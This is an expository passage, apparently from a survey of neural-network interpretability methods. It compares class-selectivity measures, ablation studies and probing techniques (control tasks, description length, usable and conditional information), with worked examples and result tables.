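Mutual information measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class. Identifying one class out of ten takes 3.32 bits, and the half-and-half unit provides 1 bit by ruling out half of the classes. Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutual information because, as they acknowledge, their index gives a low score to a unit with some information about many classes. However, estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be above zero even for a unit unrelated to the classes. To account for this, *Emergence of hybrid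 computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares each neuron's value with 10,000 values from shuffled data.

Kullback-Leibler selectivity (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018, *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*) measures how much a unit's activity on one class differs from its activity overall, for the class where the difference is largest. A perfect detector of one class out of ten would score 3.32 bits. Maximum informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, for the class and threshold that make it largest. Specificity is the share of images from other classes that leave the unit off. The dog unit scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. These two measures seem the most sensible for finding detectors of a single class, since they rank the dog unit first and the rare unit last.

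The index also becomes easier to satisfy as the number of classes grows. A unit that is always on for $k$ out of $C$ classes, and off for the rest, has an index of

$$\frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}$$

The selectivity index is 0.38 for a unit that responds equally to 5 classes out of 10 and not at all to the rest. For 100 classes out of 1,000, it is 0.82, even though the unit responds no more to any one of the 100 than to the others. The index is even more misleading for a unit that is on for 10% of the images in one class and 0.1% of the images in each of the other 999. This unit's index is 0.98, yet it is off for 90% of the images in the first class, and 91% of the images that activate it belong to other classes.

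### How selective real units are

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that precision and the class selectivity index both made units look far more selective than they were. They recorded more than 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The units with the highest scores missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. No unit was "localist", a term for units that respond more strongly to every image of one class than to any image of another class.

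Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That seems too strong, because they compared the units in AlexNet with the network's own output classes. ImageNet treats each breed of dog as a separate class, so a unit that responded to all dogs and nothing else would count as a poor detector of any one breed. Their claim that a high index does not make a unit a good classifier is better supported.

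Class selectivity generally rises with depth. In VGG-M, another image classifier, Rafegas and colleagues found no class-selective neurons in the shallowest layers, but more than half of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer had a ranking-based index above 0.6, meaning their top 100 images came from fewer than about 40 classes. The share of colour-selective neurons fell from 40% in the first layer to around 20% in the deeper ones.

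The number of units counted as selective can vary several-fold with the measure used. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity in a network that recognises both faces and objects. An index that counts a unit as selective if it responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things labelled up to 20% of units as face-selective, while the other three measures, all statistical tests, labelled at most 3%. They also disabled channels to rank how much each mattered for recognising faces. The index matched this ranking better than the other measures did, but the absolute correlation was only 0.29. Classifiers trained to identify faces from the channels each measure picked were about equally accurate for all four measures.

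Recent studies of language models use other measures. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by how strongly they activate a neuron and computes average precision, which is high if sentences with the concept come near the top. If there are two such sentences and they rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The rare unit above would score about 0.11, compared with 0.10 for a random ranking. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) compares several measures on a model of images and text, including one that uses the whole distribution of a neuron's responses instead of the mean.

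*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) measures selectivity without labelled classes, by testing whether a neuron's output affects a few words in the vocabulary much more than the rest. It uses excess kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. This selectivity was higher in larger models among "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other networks, but stayed near zero among other neurons. The measure covers only a neuron's effect on output words, so a neuron could score highly without responding to any particular kind of input.

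### Removing one neuron at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter by setting each unit's activation to zero and measuring how much the network's loss on test images increased. If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should have done the most damage. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Results with mutual information were similar but slightly less consistent.

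Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation made units less selective while increasing the mutual information in each one. The drop in selectivity fits Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that batch normalisation reduces the number of unique detectors. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and warned that methods focused on such units may be misleading.

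*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. These results don't contradict those of Morcos and colleagues, because losing a specialised unit barely changes overall accuracy. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points.

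Zhou and colleagues report the largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes when a unit is removed, so some of that drop must be luck. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed the outcome at random on 4% of images, for better as often as for worse, the largest drop would typically be about 4 points. But chance can't explain the main result, because removing any one of more than half the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in some class, and removing random directions in the same layer lowered accuracy on individual classes less than removing units did.

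Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger maximum drop in accuracy on a single class, but a smaller change in overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal. On units from two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time using class selectivity and 39% using IoU with labelled concepts. This is far above chance for 365 classes, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

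### Redundancy and groups of neurons

Suppose a network has ten identical units that each output 1 for a dog, and it answers "dog" if their total is above 5. Removing any one unit leaves a total of 9, so the network still recognises dogs. A researcher who tests the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, yet removing any five would stop the network from recognising dogs. A small effect from removing one unit can therefore mean either that the unit does nothing or that other units do the same job.

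Neurons can also be informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a two-class task in which the class depends on whether exactly one of two on-off neurons is on. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it completely, so any measure of single neurons would rate both as useless.

To account for redundancy, researchers can remove many neurons one at a time, in order of some score, and track how accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues did this for each class, at every step removing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

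Amjad and colleagues removed neurons in order of mutual information or Kullback-Leibler selectivity, averaging over at least 35 networks for each setting. When they ranked neurons across a whole network, they got much the same result as Morcos and colleagues, and removing the neurons with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. Within a single layer, however, removing the high-scoring neurons generally did the most damage.

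This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points. Two neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. The more selective neuron matters more in both layers, but across all four neurons, higher selectivity is associated with a smaller loss of accuracy. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detected general features that all later layers depended on, while many later neurons were informative but redundant. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, about 250 neurons had to be removed before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of them were enough for full accuracy.

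This can't fully explain the conflict, although Amjad and colleagues believe it does, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately, and it was still negative in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network. The layer-by-layer result was also less clear in networks with batch normalisation or with sigmoid activations (an alternative to ReLU), and Amjad and colleagues studied only fully connected networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tested a large convolutional network and found that removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random in three of the network's four blocks. It did more damage only in the last block, just before the output.

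### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has a limit that removing more neurons can't fix. It shows what happens when a network loses a neuron that the rest of it learned to rely on, but not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by controlling selectivity during training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, and they added a term to it:

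$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

The extra term is called a regulariser. Selective units increase the loss when $\alpha$ is negative, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive $\alpha$ makes training increase it. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers so that wide layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

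| Network and dataset | Usual mean index | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

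The mean index in ResNet20 is 0.22, which means that a typical unit is about 1.6 times as active for its most activating class as for the others. When the index is reduced 20-fold, the difference is only about 2%, and the network still classifies nearly as well. Reducing selectivity in ResNet18 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% at the best setting, and accuracy began to fall only when selectivity was below about a third of its usual level.

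Increasing selectivity significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. In ResNet20, accuracy might have dropped partly because many units stopped responding to anything, but it still collapsed after they changed the activation function to prevent this. They also checked whether units had a higher index because they were silent on nearly all images, like the rare unit. Most units were still active on over 80% of images when accuracy had already dropped by several points.

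### Selectivity hidden in other directions

A network could satisfy the regulariser without becoming meaningfully less selective. For example, rotating a layer's axes would lower every unit's selectivity index but keep the same selective directions. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

They first used canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes, to compare the layers of different networks. Regularised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, at every setting except the weakest one in ResNet18. This would not be expected if the regulariser had only rotated the axes. They then searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the regulariser got stronger, which suggests that selectivity had fallen in every direction.

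However, the maximum was always higher than the selectivity of the units themselves, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed with the strength of the regulariser. This makes sense because the output layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so directions that distinguish the classes must exist just before it. The size of the maximum is also hard to interpret. Activations along an arbitrary direction can be negative, so Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the lowest value before computing the index, which means a single extreme image can change the index. For example, a direction with means of 5 and 1 and a lowest value of 0 has an index of 0.67. If one unusual image has a value of −4, the subtraction changes the means to 9 and 5, and the index falls to 0.29.

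Leavitt and Morcos's regulariser did make units less selective, although later layers could still recover the classes by combining them. A network could also lower the index by adding a constant to every activation, which would not make its units less informative. But adding a constant doesn't change the order in which images activate a unit. Precision depends only on that order, and the regulariser reduced precision too.

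### Selectivity early in training

Ranadive and colleagues investigated why networks learn so many selective units if they don't need them, by tracking a ResNet-50 as it learned to classify ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block. In two of the three earlier blocks, removing the most selective channels did clearly more damage in the first epochs than later, though still less than removing random channels.

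Ranadive and colleagues then used the regulariser of Leavitt and Morcos to suppress class selectivity in the early and middle layers. Suppressing it from the start made the network significantly less accurate. If they waited until epoch 5, the network was almost as accurate as an ordinary one, and waiting until epoch 1 was enough to get this result. They suggest that the network is close to linear at first, so all of its layers learn crude class detectors together, and that many of the selective neurons in the trained network are left over from this stage.

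The experiment doesn't quite show that early selectivity is essential. The harm was significant only with a very strong regulariser, and at $\alpha = -1$ there was little difference. At the main setting of $\alpha = -20$, a mean index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, almost as much as the classification error of an untrained network with 1,000 classes (about 6.9). A penalty this large could have disrupted learning even if selectivity itself was unimportant. Increasing selectivity in the same period was also harmful. A network that Ranadive and colleagues regularised for only the first four epochs had caught up by about epoch 20.

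### What "neither necessary nor sufficient" means

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, because networks with much less of it can be just as accurate and adding more doesn't help. Both claims are about what a network could learn, so a network that has learned selective units may still use them. For example, removing the bed unit seriously damages the network's recognition of bedrooms, even if another network could manage without such a unit.

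The results are mainly a reason not to assume that the most selective neurons explain how a network works. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". That is reasonable for explaining overall accuracy, but less so for finding out why a network confuses two particular classes, because removing single units can have large effects on individual classes.

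Whether selectivity is harmful depends on the test, and accuracy on clean images is only one test. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested regularised networks on altered images. Reducing selectivity raised accuracy by up to 4 points on images with natural damage such as noise or blur, but made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes.

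These experiments leave open whether selectivity for simpler features matters. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes, and a unit that responds to edges or wheels may have a low class selectivity index because many classes contain them. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found in 2018 that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones, and Dalvi and colleagues found the same in 2019 for units selective for linguistic features.

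## Probe accuracy and control tasks

A probe predicts a property from all the activations in a layer at once, so it can detect a property that no single unit matches. Its usual score is accuracy, the share of new examples it labels correctly. High accuracy may mean that the activations make the property easy to read, but the probe is itself a trained model and may have learned the task on its own.

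### Training a probe

Researchers freeze the weights of a trained network, run labelled text through it, and record the activations for each word at one layer. They then train a classifier to predict the label from those activations. The simplest classifier is a linear probe,

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $A$ and $b$ are learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A non-linear probe has one or more hidden layers between $h$ and the output, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

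Belinkov asks whether a probe score such as 87.8 is high or low. Researchers usually compare it with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label or training the same probe on a network with random weights. Probes on random networks often score surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model with a layer of context-free word vectors followed by two layers that take in the rest of the sentence. A linear probe on the first of these two layers identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. A linear probe on an untrained network that processed the same word vectors reached 96.3%.

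Memorisation can explain much of a probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word can learn that "the" is a determiner and "dog" a noun. Only ambiguous words such as "love" require it to use information about the context.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a control task, in which the labels are random. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

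1. Take a corpus with part-of-speech labels. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, which has 45.
2. For each distinct word (or "word type"), draw one label at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
3. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the random labels, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.

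Nothing about the word "dogs" suggests the label "preposition", so the probe has to memorise the label for each word separately. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also appear in the training data. If 97% of the words do, and the probe guesses 10% of the others correctly, its expected accuracy is at most 97.3%.

Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on these random ones.

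Hewitt and Liang also tested dependency edges, where the probe must find each word's grammatical parent. In "the dog barked", for example, the parent of "dog" is "barked". The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: its parent is always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. The simplest probe for predicting parents is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by multiplying their activations together with learned weights.

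| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
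| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorisation. For dependency edges, the hidden layer raised accuracy on the real edges by 3.3 points, so some of the information may be present in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract. But the probe with the hidden layer was more accurate on the random rules than on the real edges.

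Dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time. At a rate of 40%, it made the non-linear part-of-speech probes slightly less selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 16.6, with accuracy of 97.2% on the real labels and 80.6% on the random ones. Using less training data also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but it lowered accuracy on the real labels for dependency edges.

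The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The tuned linear probe also squeezes the activations through 10 dimensions, so it has about as many weights as the tuned probe with one hidden layer. The main difference is that the hidden layer applies a ReLU. With it, accuracy on the random labels was 80.6%, compared with 64.0% without. (Researchers can also restrict which activations a probe sees, as k-sparse probes do by using only k units.)

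Hewitt and Liang also found that linear and non-linear probes made different mistakes. The non-linear probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that ELMo itself may not represent.

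### Two layers in opposite orders

Earlier studies had concluded that ELMo's first contextual layer represents parts of speech better than its second, because probes on it were more accurate. The second layer scores higher on selectivity, however. The linear probe had 97.2% accuracy and a selectivity of 26.0 on the first layer, and 96.6% accuracy and a selectivity of 31.4 on the second.

These figures imply accuracies of 71.2% and 65.2% on the control task's random labels. The second layer's advantage in selectivity therefore comes entirely from the control task, where the probe scored 6 points lower than it did on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a clue to the part of speech. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy may not reflect a better representation of parts of speech. The second layer's higher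 selectivity shows only that words are harder to memorise from it, which doesn't make its representation of parts of speech better either.

For dependency edges, the reversal depended on the probe. A probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the network's first layer (92.5% against 89.5%) but more selective on the second (1.4 against −1.0). The bilinear probe was more accurate on the first layer (89.7% against 84.5%) and also slightly more selective there (6.7 against 6.2).

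### Does it matter if the probe learns the task?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. Their first premise is that probing should measure how much information the activations $R$ contain about the label $T$. This is the mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

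where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known.

Their second premise is that a probe's expected loss in bits can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, which nobody can calculate directly. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a minimum for the information $R$ contains about $T$. For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT, another language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations contain at least about 3.38 bits of that information. A worse probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a minimum of only 3.11 bits.

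Researchers should therefore always choose the most accurate probe, however complex it is. It doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task", because it could predict the labels of new examples only by using information in the activations.

BERT almost certainly produces different activations for every sentence, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from them. This means that processing the sentence removes no information about its grammar, and it can't add any either. BERT's activations must therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. The same would be true of a network with random weights, as long as no two sentences gave the same activations. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts only about language, not about the network.

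The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to learn about networks from probes has to reject the first premise. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) do so in *Conditional probing* with the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the original but is far less useful to a reader. Mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to extract an answer, which is what most researchers who prefer simple probes care about. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a reasonable goal and call for a rigorous definition of it.

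Pimentel and colleagues also propose an alternative to random labels, called a control function. It leaves the labels alone and replaces the activations with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores context. The score is the gain in information over this replacement:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

In English, the loss was 0.39 bits with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, and 0.23 bits with BERT, a gain of 0.16. BERT had the lower loss in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little data to extract everything BERT's activations contained. Even a search for the best probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

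*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found, both in theory and in experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent if the control is random. The best solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns each word's label from the training data, so choosing a probe for its selectivity means choosing one that memorises badly. Pimentel and colleagues object that people also memorise much of what they know about language, including what each word means. They add that the control task is unnaturally simple, because "love" gets the same random label whether it is a noun or a verb. These are good reasons not to choose a probe by selectivity alone, but weaker reasons not to report selectivity, since readers still need to know how much a probe could have memorised.

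### What accuracy on random labels measures

Control tasks are based on the premise that activations can't encode random labels, so success on these labels depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They also tried a method without a separate classifier, training a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the part of speech.

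| Method | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real labels | Random GPT-2, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Non-linear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

With every method, accuracy on the random labels was much lower for the random network. If the premise were true, it would have been about the same for both networks. Activations don't encode the random labels, but they can make words easier or harder to tell apart, which affects how well a probe can memorise the labels. The same problem appears with the two ELMo layers, where the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the random labels for one layer and 65.2% for the other.

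The two baselines also lead to opposite conclusions about the trained prefix. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it memorises most. Yet on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common label (12.6%), which suggests that it learns least on its own. Li and colleagues trust the random-network baseline more. Comparing a prefix with a probe is awkward because a prefix changes the network's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations, and it is safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers.

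### Which structure to keep

Random labels usually preserve some structure from the real task, and the choice of structure determines what the control can detect. Hewitt and Liang preserved word types by giving every occurrence of a word the same random label. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, did the same for the language model RoBERTa with 17 parts of speech. Their non-linear probe was 96% accurate on real labels and 63% on random ones, so its selectivity was 33, far above the 4.5 that Hewitt and Liang reported for a non-linear probe on ELMo. The studies differ in many details. For example, Starace and colleagues trained on the random labels for only as many steps as on the real ones, which may have raised selectivity because arbitrary labels generally take longer to memorise.

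*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) trained a probe to predict whether two countries share a border. Its control shuffled the answers across all pairs, which preserved none of their structure. On BERT, accuracy was 86% with the real answers and 51% with the shuffled ones. But memorising shuffled answers doesn't help with new pairs, so selectivity here is just accuracy minus chance. A probe that had learned only that island nations have no land borders would also seem selective. A stricter control could keep each country's number of neighbours and choose the neighbours at random.

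For numerical properties such as a city's location, Liétard and colleagues used a ratio of errors instead of a difference in accuracy:

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real values}}{\text{error on shuffled values}}$$

With a non-linear probe on cities, the reduction was 0.48 for BERT and 0.67 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Across the tests, the average error was still 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so a large reduction doesn't mean a probe is precise.

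Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design a control task for properties of whole sentences. A probe can memorise a label for each word because words recur, but most sentences appear only once.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe memorise and count what it costs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for $n$ words, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover every label. Without a probe, $K$ equally likely labels take $n \log_2 K$ bits. With a probe they both know, they take

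$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the list of activations for word $i$. A label that the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also cover the cost of conveying it.

The variational code describes the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \parallel \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[C(w)\right]$$

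$w$ is the probe's weights, and $C(w)$ is the code length of all the labels given those weights, from the formula above. $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length of the weights, which is small if the weights can stay close to $\alpha$ or don't need to be precise. The second term is the code length of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$.

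The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, both train identical probes on it, and she uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat:

$$L = m \log_2 K + C_2 + C_3 + \dots + C_S$$

Here $m$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $C_j$ is the number of bits needed to send the labels in block $j$, using the probe trained on all the blocks before it. The code is short when a probe can learn from few examples. For example, 1,000 labels from four classes take 2,000 bits to send without a probe. With a probe, the first 100 labels take 200 bits. If the next 400 take 0.5 bits each and the last 500 take 0.1 each, the total is 450. Random labels might take 1.8 bits each in the second block and 1 in the third, for a total of 1,420.

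Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the length of the variational code in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
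| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, which makes sense because context-free vectors can't show whether a word like "love" is a noun or a verb. But the random labels needed a much longer code. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, so it finds a small probe without a separate search for the right size. On the first contextual layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

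Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Of ten probe designs tested on the word vectors, eight had higher accuracy on the random labels than on the real ones, but all ten produced a shorter code for the real labels. Changing the random seed could change which contextual layer had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose contextual layers had random weights. On the first layer, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, whose code was 31% longer. The variational and online codes did not always rank the two networks the same way. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the random network's second layer had a slightly shorter variational code than the trained network's (54,300 bits against 56,800) but a longer online code (65,000 against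 55,000).

Description length measures ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues had left undefined. A probe can still memorise labels, but doing so increases the description length. Researchers also have to choose the probe, and to decide which weights get short descriptions or how Alice and Bob train.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep the idea of information but restrict who can use it. They start with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that a reader may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest expected loss that any function in the family can achieve:

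$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. The family must let the reader ignore $X$, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible function, it equals mutual information.

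In the earlier example, the label depends on whether exactly one of two on-off units is on. If all four combinations are equally common, the pair contains 1 bit of mutual information about the label, but no linear probe can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. If the next layer adds a unit that is on only when exactly one of the two is on, a linear probe can read the label from that unit. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that a network's activations are no more informative than the sentence therefore doesn't apply to usable information.

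The definition also makes the choice of probe part of the question. Linear and non-linear probes measure the information that different kinds of model can use, so neither has to be the correct one. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, because Xu and colleagues can bound the likely error in terms of the amount of data and the complexity of the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information to compare the representations in different networks.

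Usable information doesn't distinguish answers the probe has memorised from answers it can read from the representation. If a linear probe can identify each word and look up its part of speech, the result counts as usable information. Comparing that result with a word-identity baseline requires an additional measurement.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often account for word identity by probing both the contextual activations and the context-free word vectors, then subtracting the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing and show how it can mislead. Suppose word identity is enough to label the parts of speech of 90 words out of 100, and a layer represents the parts of speech of only the other 10. A probe on the word vectors gets about 90 right, and a probe on the layer gets perhaps 30. The difference is −60, even though the layer represents the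 parts of speech of the 10 words that the word vectors can't label.

Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline $B$ as well as the layer's activations $\phi(X)$, and compares it with a probe that has only the baseline:

$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

In the example, the first probe can get all 100 right, so the score is 10. If performance is the negative of the loss, the method estimates conditional usable information:

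$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

Hewitt and colleagues revisited ELMo's layers with linear probes and 17 parts of speech. Baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. Word identity therefore seems to explain part of the first layer's advantage, as Hewitt and Liang had guessed, but the first layer still scores higher. The gap also narrowed for the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

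| Measure of parts of speech | First layer | Second layer | Layer that ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity of linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Description length (thousand bits, lower is better) | 85 | 103 | First |
| Baselined usable information (bits) | 0.20 | 0.16 | First |
| Conditional usable information (bits) | 0.22 | 0.20 | First |

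The probes and datasets differ between some rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The second layer does better only on selectivity, and that advantage comes from the random labels. The conditional score is a more direct answer to the original question because it measures what each layer adds beyond word identity, whereas selectivity measures how hard word identity is to exploit.

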